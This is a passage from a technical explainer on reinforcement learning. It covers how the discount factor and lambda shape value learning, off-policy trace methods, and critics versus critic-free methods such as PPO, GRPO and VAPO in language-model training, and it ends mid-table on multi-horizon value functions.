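With gamma = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for lambda = 0, about 0.91 for lambda = 0.9, and 0 for lambda = 1. If each round uses enough data to average out chance events, the error takes up to 69 rounds to halve with lambda = 0 and about seven with lambda = 0.9, and it disappears after one round with lambda = 1.

Gamma and lambda always appear multiplied together in the trace, but they have different effects, as the corridor shows when the agent always continues after s1.

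| gamma | lambda | gamma × lambda | Learned value of continuing from s1 | Better choice at s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | continue |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.656 | continue |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | exit |

In the first and last rows, traces vanish after one move. The learner in the first row still learns about the final reward because its target includes gamma × V(x₁). A low lambda keeps the information horizon short early in training, before value has had time to spread, but does not change the objective horizon.

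### When the formula cannot fit the true values

With function approximation, lambda can affect the final values as well as the speed of learning. In an example from van Seijen and colleagues, the agent passes through two states, the first worth 2 and the second worth 0. The learner must estimate both with a single parameter, w, so the best compromise is w = 1.

Suppose gamma is 1, the first move gives a reward of 2 and the second gives nothing. With lambda = 0, the TD error in the first state is 2 + w − w, which is 2 whatever w is, and the TD error in the second state is −w. These cancel only when w = 2, so w settles at twice the best compromise of 1. With traces, the second error also corrects the first state's estimate, and w settles at 2/(1 + lambda), which is 1.33 for lambda = 0.5 and 1 for lambda = 1.

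Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general result for linear formulas. If the formula can represent the true values, TD learning finds them for every lambda. If it can't, the final error is no more than the error of the best possible fit multiplied by:

(1 − gamma × lambda)/(1 − gamma)

With gamma = 0.99, this factor is 100 for lambda = 0, about 11 for lambda = 0.9 and 1 for lambda = 1. The errors are averages over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. The proof assumes on-policy data from one endless run and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

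This is a worst-case bound, and a one-step learner will often do much better. But a critic with lambda = 0 can have poor long-range values even after unlimited training, just because its formula is slightly too restrictive. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy ask why anyone would then set lambda below 1, and point to experiments in which a lower lambda made learning much faster. They also describe two cases outside the proof's assumptions where the estimates diverge, one with off-policy data and one with a nonlinear formula.

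### Training a policy with the same sum

An actor needs to know whether an action was better or worse than its usual behaviour. The exact measure of this is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Generalised advantage estimation, the method Schulman and colleagues studied, estimates it with the sum of TD errors from the lambda-return:

A = d₀ + (gamma × lambda) × d₁ + (gamma × lambda)² × d₂ + …

The actor uses this sum as it would use a single TD error. The sum equals the one-step TD error when lambda = 0 and the full return minus the critic's estimate when lambda = 1.

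The effect of lambda depends on how good the critic is. Suppose gamma is 0.9 and every estimate in the corridor is still 0. Exiting at s1 has an advantage of 0.3. If the agent instead walks to the end, continuing from s1 has an advantage of (0.9 × lambda)⁴, which is 0 when lambda is 0, 0.27 when it is 0.8 and 0.53 when it is 0.95. While the critic's estimates are all 0, lambda therefore works like extra discounting, and the actor's updates favour exiting unless lambda is above about 0.82.

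If the critic is exact for an agent that always continues, every TD error along the corridor is 0, so continuing has an advantage of 0. Exiting at s1 then has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.656 = −0.356. Both advantages are the same for every lambda.

Schulman and colleagues explain that an exact critic turns the delayed effect of an action into an immediate one. The first TD error then reflects everything the action is expected to change, and the later ones average zero, so giving them less weight reduces noise without adding bias. Lambda below 1 therefore adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas gamma below 1 adds bias even with an exact critic, because they aim to maximise undiscounted total reward.

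In experiments with simulated robots that learned to walk and stand up, walking on two legs worked best with a gamma of 0.99 to 0.995 and a lambda of 0.96 to 0.99. One-step errors were too biased to work well. With gamma = 0.99 and lambda = 0.96, the weights on the TD errors add up to about 20, compared with 100 for the discount weights on rewards. The actor therefore learns mainly from the TD errors of the next 20 or so moves and relies on the critic for rewards further away.

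They also had to update the actor before the critic. A critic that had just fitted the latest data perfectly would make every TD error zero, and the actor would learn nothing. (Most reinforcement learning on language models avoids relying on a critic in this way, because it uses full returns, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.)

### When the data come from another policy

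Deeper targets include rewards from later actions, which is a drawback for off-policy learners such as Q-learning because those actions may be worse than the ones the learner would choose. A one-step target avoids this problem, since its only real reward comes from the action whose value the learner is estimating.

Suppose gamma is 0.9 and the recorded agent tossed a fair coin in every state of the corridor to decide whether to exit. One-step Q-learning on these data learns the correct value of continuing from s1, 0.656. A learner that uses full returns learns a value of only 0.276, because most of the recorded walks ended early. Exiting is worth 0.3, so this learner exits. Its target includes more real rewards, yet its behaviour is more short-sighted. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem and Ghogho, 2026) describes this underestimation as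 a pessimistic bias that grows with the horizon.

Two older versions of Q-learning with traces handle the problem differently. Watkins's version sets all traces to zero whenever the agent takes an action that the learner does not rate highest. This removes the bias, but the traces become very short when the agent explores often. Jing Peng and Ronald Williams's 1996 version keeps the traces despite the bias. Daley shows that Peng's version converges to the values of a mixed policy, which copies the recorded behaviour with probability lambda and otherwise takes the best action. In the coin-tossing example, its value for continuing from s1 would be 0.37 with lambda = 0.5 and 0.276 with lambda = 1. Even so, Peng's version often learns faster, and PQN, the agent without a target network, uses it.

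Importance sampling instead corrects the data by multiplying each return by a ratio: the probability that the target policy would have taken the recorded later actions, divided by the probability that the recorded agent would. If the target policy always continues and the recorded agent continues half the time, the ratio is 2 for each continue and 0 for each exit. After the first move from s1 there are four more choices, so on average one walk in 16 gets a weight of 16 and the rest get 0. The weighted returns are correct on average but vary widely, and with 20 later choices the nonzero weight would be about a million. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in language-model training, where including more ratios lowers the bias but can raise the variance.

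Retrace, from *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2016), limits these ratios. At each recorded action, it multiplies the trace by gamma and by:

lambda × min(1, target policy's probability/recorded policy's probability)

This number never exceeds 1, which keeps the variance from growing exponentially (*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators*, 2021). The cap does not change the values that the estimates converge to, because each TD error in Retrace uses the target policy's average value in the next state. The error therefore averages zero when the estimates are correct, whichever actions the recorded agent took. Retrace converges for any pair of policies if the estimates are stored in a table.

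An earlier method, Tree Backup, is equally safe but multiplies the trace by the target policy's probability of the action. If both policies choose between two actions with equal probability, no correction is necessary, but Tree Backup still halves the trace at each move, leaving about 3% after five moves. Retrace with lambda = 1 does not shrink the trace, apart from discounting. Both methods cut traces based on each action separately, and *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that they cannot restore a trace once they have cut it, even if later actions suggest that the cut was unnecessary.

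V-trace, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies similar caps when the learner estimates the values of states instead of actions. One cap limits the trace and affects only the speed of learning. The other limits the weight of each TD error and can change the values that the learner converges to. Suppose the recorded agent in the corridor exits half the time and the target policy exits one time in ten. With both caps at 1, V-trace converges to the values of a policy that exits one time in six. Raising the second cap to 1.8 would give the target policy's values but increase the variance.

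These methods don't help Q-learning much. Its target policy always takes the best action, so the ratio is zero for every other action, which sets the trace to zero, as in Watkins's version. Daley instead shrinks the trace by a fixed factor, the gate, after each exploratory action. A gate of 0 gives Watkins's method and a gate of 1 gives Peng's.

Daley tested 9,261 combinations of gate, lambda and step size on a row of 19 states, with an agent that moved left or right at random. Over the first 500 moves, the best combination had a gate of 0.45 and lambda = 1, and it learned significantly faster than either older method did at its own best settings. Longer training would have favoured Watkins's method, which is unbiased in the long run.

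### Multi-step targets in deep learning

Rainbow (Hessel et al., 2018) combined DQN with six improvements, including three-step returns. When the improvements were removed individually, the median Atari score fell most without three-step returns or prioritised replay. Rainbow made no off-policy correction, so the faster spread of value apparently outweighed the bias on those games.

Most deep learners use n-step or lambda-returns but not eligibility traces. Traces need moves in sequence, but these learners train on batches of stored moves in random order (experience replay). Daley notes that recent deep methods with traces still tend to be less stable than replay methods and to need more data.

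In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) tried to make traces more stable. An ordinary TD update treats the target as fixed, even though changing the parameters also changes the target. Gradient TD methods account for this change with a second network that predicts the TD error. Elelimy and colleagues extended these methods to lambda-returns and then derived equivalent updates that use traces.

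Their trace-based learner updates after every move and stores no past moves, which suits devices with little memory. It beat StreamQ, an earlier learner of this kind, on all five simplified Atari games they tried. A version that used lambda-returns beat PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, on two simulated robot tasks and matched it on two others. They tuned their own method but ran StreamQ and PPO with standard settings, which may account for some of the difference.

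The neural-network version of their preferred update has no convergence proof yet. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an off-policy gradient TD method with traces converges under linear function approximation. Earlier proofs covered only variants that constrain the parameters to set limits.

Ghanem and Ghogho reduce the off-policy bias of n-step targets without using ratios or cutting anything. Their learner gives an error more weight when the target is above the estimate than when it is below, four times as much at their chosen setting. Suppose it trains on the coin-tossing data with n = 2 and already has the correct value of s5. The target for continuing from s3 is 0.81 when the recorded agent continued at s4 and 0.27 when it exited. An ordinary learner would converge to the average, 0.54, while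 theirs would converge to 0.70, closer to the true value of 0.81.

Across 27 robot-arm and navigation tasks, the method performed about as well overall as Long-Horizon Q-learning, another recent multi-step method, and trained faster. Its weighting works best when outcomes depend only on the agent's actions. If chance also affects them, the learner gives extra weight to lucky outcomes as well as good choices, so its estimates can be too high.

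## Critics in the training of language models

The choice of lambda matters even more in training language models, where an answer can be thousands of steps long and earn a single reward at the end. Critics failed badly on these tasks with the settings that engineers had used for simulated robots and video games. Many engineers dropped the critic, and their models still learned long chains of reasoning. Others have since made critics work, but researchers disagree about whether a critic is worth the resources it requires.

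### An answer as an episode

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most training methods treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. The next state is the same text with one more token, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The reward is usually 0 until the answer is complete. Then a program checks the answer, or a reward model (a network trained to predict people's preferences) scores it.

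Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set gamma to 1. A lower gamma would favour short answers. Even at gamma = 0.999, a reward of 1 at the end of a correct 10,000-token answer would be worth about 0.00005 at its first token.

If gamma is 1 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. The critic is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces one number. It has to estimate this probability after every token, including the first few, when nearly all the reasoning is still to come.

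Agents that browse websites or write software receive text from their environment between their own tokens. Some methods therefore treat each turn, meaning everything the model writes before the environment responds, as one action. This shortens the chain of actions, since 20,000 tokens may make up only 50 turns.

### What lambda = 0.95 does to a long answer

PPO, the actor-critic method that engineers first used to train chatbots, calculates each token's advantage using generalised advantage estimation, usually with lambda = 0.95. If gamma = 1, the final reward has the following direct weight in a token's advantage:

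| Tokens before the end | lambda = 0.95 | lambda = 0.99 | lambda = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.00005 |

At lambda = 0.95 the weights on the TD errors add up to 20, about the same as for the simulated robots. So when a token ruins the answer 1,000 tokens before the end, the policy learns this only if the critic's estimate drops soon afterwards.

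The same problem affects the critic if its own targets use this lambda. Each target extends about 20 tokens ahead on average, so information about the final reward would pass through roughly 500 successive estimates to reach the start of a 10,000-token answer, or fewer if the network generalises well.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) With ordinary PPO, the model's scores fell soon after training began and its answers became much shorter. The program that checked the answers did not reward them for being short, so the researchers looked for the cause in the critic.

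Yuan and colleagues started their critic as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. A reward model learns to score only complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its estimates therefore rise as the text gets longer. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.001 with every token, whatever the token is. With lambda = 0.95, tokens far from the end then get an undeserved advantage of about 0.02. Ten tokens before the end, this advantage is only about 0.008, because there are fewer TD errors left to add up. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their critic and concluded that it made the model favour early tokens and cut its reasoning short.

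Their remedy was to train the critic before changing the policy. They froze the language model, had it generate answers, and trained the critic on complete returns, with lambda = 1. The critic's error fell quickly at first, as its estimates moved into the right range, and then more slowly, as it learned which tokens made success more likely. More pretraining was not always better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 20.6% of the test problems with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150.

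The critic and the policy also used different lambdas. The critic kept lambda = 1 throughout, so it learned from the final reward at every token without bootstrapping. Complete returns are less noisy here than in robotics because there is only one reward. The policy used a lower lambda, so its updates still relied on the critic's estimates. The model solved 34.3% of the problems with a policy lambda of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. The drop at 1 suggests that bootstrapping helped the policy, probably by reducing noise.

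When lambda is below 1, using a critic in this way biases the policy's updates if the critic's later estimates contain errors. Yuan and colleagues argue that using any critic in this way adds no bias, but their argument holds only for the estimate that the learner subtracts as a baseline.

The same company, ByteDance, built a larger system on these ideas. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's lambda depend on the length of the answer:

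lambda = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, so the weights on the TD errors always add up to 5% of the answer's length. Even then, the final reward has a direct weight of only about two billionths at the first token, so the policy still depends on the critic to predict how the answer will turn out.

Both papers report the percentage of problems solved on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), including results for versions with one part removed.

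| Training method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8 | 47 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate lambdas | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-dependent lambda | not used | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

The figures from Yuan and colleagues are for a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At about 16,000, their method reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

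The two papers appear to have removed the separate lambdas in opposite ways. The 29.4% matches Yuan and colleagues' result for a lambda of 1 for both the critic and the policy. *VAPO* attributes its drop to the reward fading as it propagates back, which suggests that the critic's lambda was also below 1. If so, both changes hurt performance, and it works best to train the critic on complete returns (a lambda of 1) and the policy with a slightly lower lambda.

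The 13-point lead over GRPO in the second column reflects more than the value of a critic. Four of the seven changes to PPO, such as extra imitation of correct answers, do not involve the critic, and removing any one of these four lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. DAPO, a critic-free method that shares some of these four, scored 50.

### Training without a critic

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same prompt. Each token's advantage is the reward for its answer minus the average reward of the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in the correct answers gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

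GRPO does not bootstrap, because its advantage calculation contains no estimate of a later state's value. It gives the outcome the same weight at the first token as at the last, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 100,000. A model can therefore learn to take an early step whose benefit appears only thousands of tokens later. Long-range optimisation does not depend on a critic, so removing one does not make the learner myopic.

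However, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. If the model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, the mistake gets the same credit, 0.75, as the correction. These errors average out over many samples, because helpful tokens appear more often in correct answers, but much of each update is noise. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found that most reasoning steps barely change a model's chance of solving a problem. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, and it has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

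Kazemnejad and colleagues assigned credit to individual reasoning steps without a learned critic. From each step, the model finishes the answer nine times, and the average reward is the value estimate. This is easy with text because the model can return to any earlier state by rereading the partial answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the method beat both PPO and GRPO. Each round of training took longer than with PPO, but the method matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

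### Whether critics can tell good actions from bad

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested how accurately PPO's critic judged steps. They estimated the true value of each step by finishing the answer from there 256 times, then gave the critic five possible next steps and checked whether it rated the best one highest. For most of training, its accuracy was close to chance (one in five). Yet its explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which engineers would normally consider good.

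These results are compatible because some problems are much harder than others. A critic could predict rewards well overall by recognising only how hard each problem is, but to rank the next steps within one problem, it would have to detect much smaller differences.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, looked at whether distance from the end makes this worse. They used household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and shopping on a simulated website (WebShop). From a given point in an episode, they sampled several actions and played each one out several times to estimate its value. They then checked how often PPO's critic put pairs of actions in the same order as these estimates. They divided the starting points into three groups by the number of steps left. Accuracy fell with distance and approached chance (one in two) in the furthest group. Explained variance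 fell too, and the critic's accuracy rose and fell during training instead of improving steadily.

Part of the decline may come from the test itself. If two early actions lead to success 52% and 50% of the time, and the researchers play each out 16 times, even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about 55% of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from the test whether the critic fails at long range or the early actions differ very little.

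The paper's method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. This output learns directly from the final outcome at every step, without bootstrapping. An action gets credit for changes in the predicted probability over the following steps, with later changes weighted by lambda. The learner reduces this credit when recent predictions have been poor. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rates were as follows.

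| Task | PPO | GRPO | BEACON | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 24.0 | 49.1 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 79.7 | 83.8 |

BEACON has no critic but uses milestones within each task to give credit to individual steps. It comes within 2 to 4 points of SCALE, so most of SCALE's lead over GRPO may come from finer credit assignment, which doesn't require a learned value function.

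On BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions, SCALE scored 51.75 with a different model and PPO scored 36.25. Giving each action credit only for the immediate change in predicted success lowered SCALE's score to 39.75, below the 46.25 it got with no success credit. A single change in the critic's estimate was apparently a worse guide than having no success credit, which fits the poor rankings in the first test.

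It is less clear why predicting success helps, because in a task with one final reward of 0 or 1, the expected return equals the probability of success, apart from any discounting. The benefit may come from how the second output learns. Judging by the paper's description, removing that output should leave little more than PPO, but the score without it was still 43.25, so something else in the set-up seems to account for part of the gain.

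### A critic that sees the answer

A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics the correct answer, the solved Sudoku grid, or the other answers in the group with their rewards.

Setting lambda to 1 for both the critic and the policy makes a token's advantage the final reward minus the critic's estimate. The policy then learns directly from the outcome, as in GRPO, and the critic only reduces noise. For example, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the critic had already estimated a 0.95 chance of success, the next token's advantage is only 0.05.

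Giving the critic extra information does not bias the policy's updates as long as that information doesn't depend on the token the critic is evaluating. A fixed reference answer meets this condition. The rest of the model's own answer fails it because later tokens depend on earlier ones. If the critic were given the whole answer, it would predict the reward exactly and every advantage would be zero.

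The researchers trained models with 4 billion parameters, using the informed critic, an ordinary critic, or GRPO's group average, with two or three runs of each. The informed critic earned the highest reward in every comparison. The ordinary critic beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, but did slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs and clearly worse at Sudoku. To judge a half-filled Sudoku grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether a solution still exists, which is most of the work of solving it, while the informed critic only has to compare the grid with the solved one it is given.

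For cases where no extra information is available, Venkatraman and colleagues suggest mixing the critic's estimate with the average reward of the other answers in the group. Training starts with the group average alone and shifts towards the critic as its predictions improve. This mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried, but did worse than the group average at Sudoku.

The comparisons matched the number of sampled answers but not the amount of computation. For Sudoku, training with a critic took six eight-GPU machines instead of four, and for the reasoning puzzles it took four instead of two. The experiments therefore don't show whether a critic is better than using the extra computation to sample more answers.

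### Disagreement over the critic's worth

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for critics in long tasks. Its method, SAO, samples one answer per prompt and updates the model as soon as that answer is ready. SAO relies on a critic because it can't compute a group average from one answer. With the same limits on update size, SAO scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.5% for GRPO. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO scored 27.0%. Engineers also used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

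Like the earlier repairs, SAO trains the critic on complete returns, but its policy depends less on bootstrapping. Its length-dependent lambda gives the final reward a direct weight of about a half at the first token, compared with two billionths in *VAPO*. Ordinary VAPO collapsed in this setting.

Hou and colleagues consider large-scale pretraining of the critic essential, but their pretrained critic is not public. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without that critic. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning tasks, while the critic-based method did better on multi-turn agent tasks. The critic-based method also fell well behind GRPO early in training, before its critic had learned much. Critics may therefore be most useful on long tasks, even though Liu and colleagues found critics' rankings least reliable far from the end.

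Researchers disagree about where in an answer critics are least accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that errors grew as the reasoning went on, while Liu and colleagues report the opposite. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. The two studies also used different tasks and measures. Researchers also haven't settled how finely a critic should divide an episode. Liu and colleagues assign a single credit to each whole action, while Hou and colleagues found that estimating values once per turn worked less well than estimating them at every token.

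Some earlier negative results for critics may reflect a poor choice of lambda. Venkatraman and colleagues lowered the policy's lambda from 1 to 0.999888 on the reasoning puzzles, so the final reward keeps 40% of its weight at the start of an 8,192-token answer. Rewards rose markedly with both the ordinary and the informed critic. DeepSeek, whose R1 model made critic-free training popular, had reported comparing only two values of lambda, 0.95 and 1.

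## Value functions shared across discount factors

Each critic so far has used one discount factor at a time, but a learner can also estimate values under several at once. Engineers have built such learners in three ways. One network can have a separate output for each discount factor, or it can take the discount factor as an input and have a single output. In both designs, the target for each estimate uses only estimates with the same discount factor. The third design puts an estimate made with one discount factor into the target for another, which can, but need not, change the values that even an ideal learner would reach.

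### Separate outputs on one network

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent that discounts the future as people and animals seem to. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A mixture of gammas can produce this pattern, though no single gamma can. If k = 1, averaging gammaᵗ over every gamma from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + t). A learner can therefore estimate hyperbolic values by using ordinary Q-learning to estimate values for a range of discount factors, then taking a weighted sum.

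Hyperbolic discounting makes sense when the agent doesn't know how risky its environment is. Using gamma = 0.9 is equivalent to not discounting but facing a 10% chance at each step that the episode ends. If that chance is unknown, averaging the discount over its possible values can give a hyperbolic curve. In a toy task with an unknown risk, value estimates that mixed several gammas had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single gamma.

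For Atari games, Fedus and colleagues gave a version of Rainbow ten outputs. The hidden layers turn the screen into a set of features, and each output calculates its own action values from them. In a simplified one-step form, the TD error for output i is:

r + gammaᵢ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)

All ten errors adjust the hidden layers, but no output's estimate enters another's target.

The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 games, but a version that learned the same ten value functions and acted only on the one with the largest gamma, 0.99, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning the extra predictions, which are called auxiliary tasks because their purpose is to improve the shared features. Across 60 games, with three runs per game, the version that acted on gamma = 0.99 scored higher than Rainbow on 39 and lower on 18. Its score rose from about 12,000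 to 65,000 in Seaquest and fell from about 22,000 to 900 in Private Eye.

The outputs also shared one prioritised replay memory. Setting each move's priority by its average TD error over all ten outputs hurt performance on some games. Early results were better when only the TD error for the largest gamma set the priority.

### Acting on a mixture

An agent that acts on a weighted sum of value functions can be far-sighted even if most of the weight is on a short horizon. In the corridor, continuing from s1 is worth 0.656 at gamma = 0.9 and only 0.0625 at gamma = 0.5, if the agent always continues afterwards. The weighted sum exceeds the 0.3 for exiting once the gamma = 0.9 value function has just over 40% of the weight.

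*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that adjusts the weights on its value estimates itself. It keeps ten separate tables, one for each discount factor (gamma), which share experience but no features. A small gating network sets the weights for each state. This network trains on the mixture's TD error with gamma = 1, while each table uses its own gamma. The design draws on neuroscience, including *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that different dopamine neurons encode value over different timescales.

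The agent faced three grid tasks in turn, each with a maximum score of about 40. The best single discount factors corresponded to horizons of 16 to 32 steps on the first task, 32 to 512 on the second and about 128 on the third. The mixture scored between 36 and 40 in all ten runs. On the third task, a large reward disappeared after a time limit. The gate put most of its weight on unsuitable discount factors in about half the runs, but the agent still learned to collect that reward every time. It did so even when an ordinary learner with the most heavily weighted discount factor failed. The remaining weight on longer horizons may explain this, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

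With a fixed mixture of discount factors, such as hyperbolic discounting, an agent can change its preference between two future rewards as they get closer. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that the agent can optimise such an objective correctly from the start of an episode only if its state includes how much time has passed.

### The discount factor as an input

Sherstan and colleagues gave the network gamma as an input along with the state, instead of adding outputs. In their Atari experiments, the learner picked eight discount factors for each move, always including 0 and 0.99. It calculated a TD error for each one, using the same gamma for the current and next estimates, and summed the updates. One set of parameters therefore produced both short- and long-range predictions.

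Such a network must learn values of very different sizes. A reward of 1 on every step is worth 1 at gamma = 0 and 100 at gamma = 0.99, so errors at long horizons could dominate the shared parameters. Sherstan and colleagues multiplied each TD error by 1 − gamma to balance them. On most games this made short-range predictions more accurate and long-range ones less accurate.

When predicting signals from a robot arm, the shared predictor was more accurate than separate ones at three of the four horizons tested, but slightly less accurate at gamma = 0.99. On Atari, sharing reduced accuracy slightly. At a horizon that no separate network had trained on, interpolating between two separate networks worked better than using the shared one.

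*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design to control an agent's actions. The network learned 32 policies, each with its own gamma, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It took the current policy's index as an input. At the start of each episode, a simple selection algorithm chose a policy based on recent undiscounted game scores.

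Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learner to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. The last game it beat was Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and includes a penalty for every missed gate. Agent57 quickly settled on a high gamma for Skiing, but needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score. An earlier agent, R2D2, could also pass that score with gamma fixed at 0.9999, but became very unstable when it used that setting on every game.

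To isolate the effect of using several discount factors, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added them and the selection algorithm to R2D2, without the bonus for unfamiliar situations. The number of games above the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54. This comparison does not separate the benefit of shared features from the benefit of choosing a suitable gamma for each game. The selection algorithm tends to select policies with high scores over whole episodes, so it is also a source of long-range optimisation.

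Agent57 trained each policy only on the games that policy had played. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, gave each policy a separate output and trained every policy on all the policies' games. Their agent passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames. Sharing the data helped on most of the eight games they used to test individual changes, though a faster way of updating targets helped more.

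Sharing data lets a short-horizon learner find out more without changing its objective. In the corridor, a learner with gamma = 0.5 that always exits at s1 never discovers the reward at the end. If it also trains on walks by an agent with gamma = 0.9, it can learn that s4 is worth 0.5 and s5 is worth 1. It still exits at s1, because that is the best choice at gamma = 0.5.

### Passing value from short horizons to long ones

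Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, introduced TD(Delta), which uses short-horizon estimates to help learn long-horizon ones. Let V_S and V_L be the values of the same policy under a shorter and a longer discount factor, gamma_S and gamma_L. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation (averaged over chance events):

V_S(s) = r + gamma_S × V_S(s′)

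V_L(s) = r + gamma_L × V_L(s′)

Let W be the difference, V_L − V_S. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the reward:

W(s) = gamma_L × V_L(s′) − gamma_S × V_S(s′)

Replacing V_L(s′) with V_S(s′) + W(s′) gives:

W(s) = (gamma_L − gamma_S) × V_S(s′) + gamma_L × W(s′)

This is another Bellman equation with discount factor gamma_L, where gamma_L − gamma_S times the shorter-horizon value of the next state replaces the reward. A learner can therefore train W with ordinary TD updates and add it to V_S to get V_L. With more than two discount factors, each difference uses the value at the next shorter horizon in the same way.

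For an agent that always continues in the corridor, the values are as follows.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_S, gamma = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| W | 0.594 | 0.604 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0 |
| V_L, gamma = 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

At s3, for example, the "reward" is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the discounted next difference is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which add up to 0.56.

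W depends on V_S, but V_S does not depend on W, because the update for V_S uses only the real reward and V_S(s′). TD(Delta) therefore does not make the short-horizon estimate more far-sighted, but it does carry short-horizon errors into the long-horizon estimate. In a long corridor, if V_S is too high by e in every state, W is too high by 0.4e/(1 − 0.9) = 4e, and V_L by 5e.

If the estimates are linear and every component has the same step size and the same product of gamma and lambda, V_S + W changes exactly as an ordinary estimate of V_L would. Any benefit must therefore come from treating the horizons differently, for instance by using fewer real rewards in the short-horizon targets. When Romoff and colleagues tested this approach on Kearns and Singh's five-state ring, it was at least as accurate as ordinary multi-step TD learning at every horizon they tried.

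The researchers also added TD(Delta) to PPO and tested it on nine Atari games. The agent acted on the sum of all the components, so it used the longest horizon. One TD(Delta) version clearly beat both ordinary PPO agents on four games, including Hero, where it scored about 29,000 against 21,000 for standard PPO. Both TD(Delta) versions did worse on Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor. Rewards came about 13 times per 100 steps in Hero but only about once per 100 steps in Zaxxon. The researchers attribute the poor results to a bias towards myopic returns. Raising the shortest horizon brought performance on those two games close to that of ordinary PPO.

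### Giving a short-horizon learner a long-range critic

The effect is very different when a short-horizon target includes long-range estimates. Suppose a learner in the corridor has gamma = 0.5 but bootstraps from a fixed critic trained at gamma = 0.9. The target for continuing from s1 is 0.5 × 0.729 ≈ 0.36, which is above the 0.3 for exiting, so the learner continues.

| Value of continuing | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
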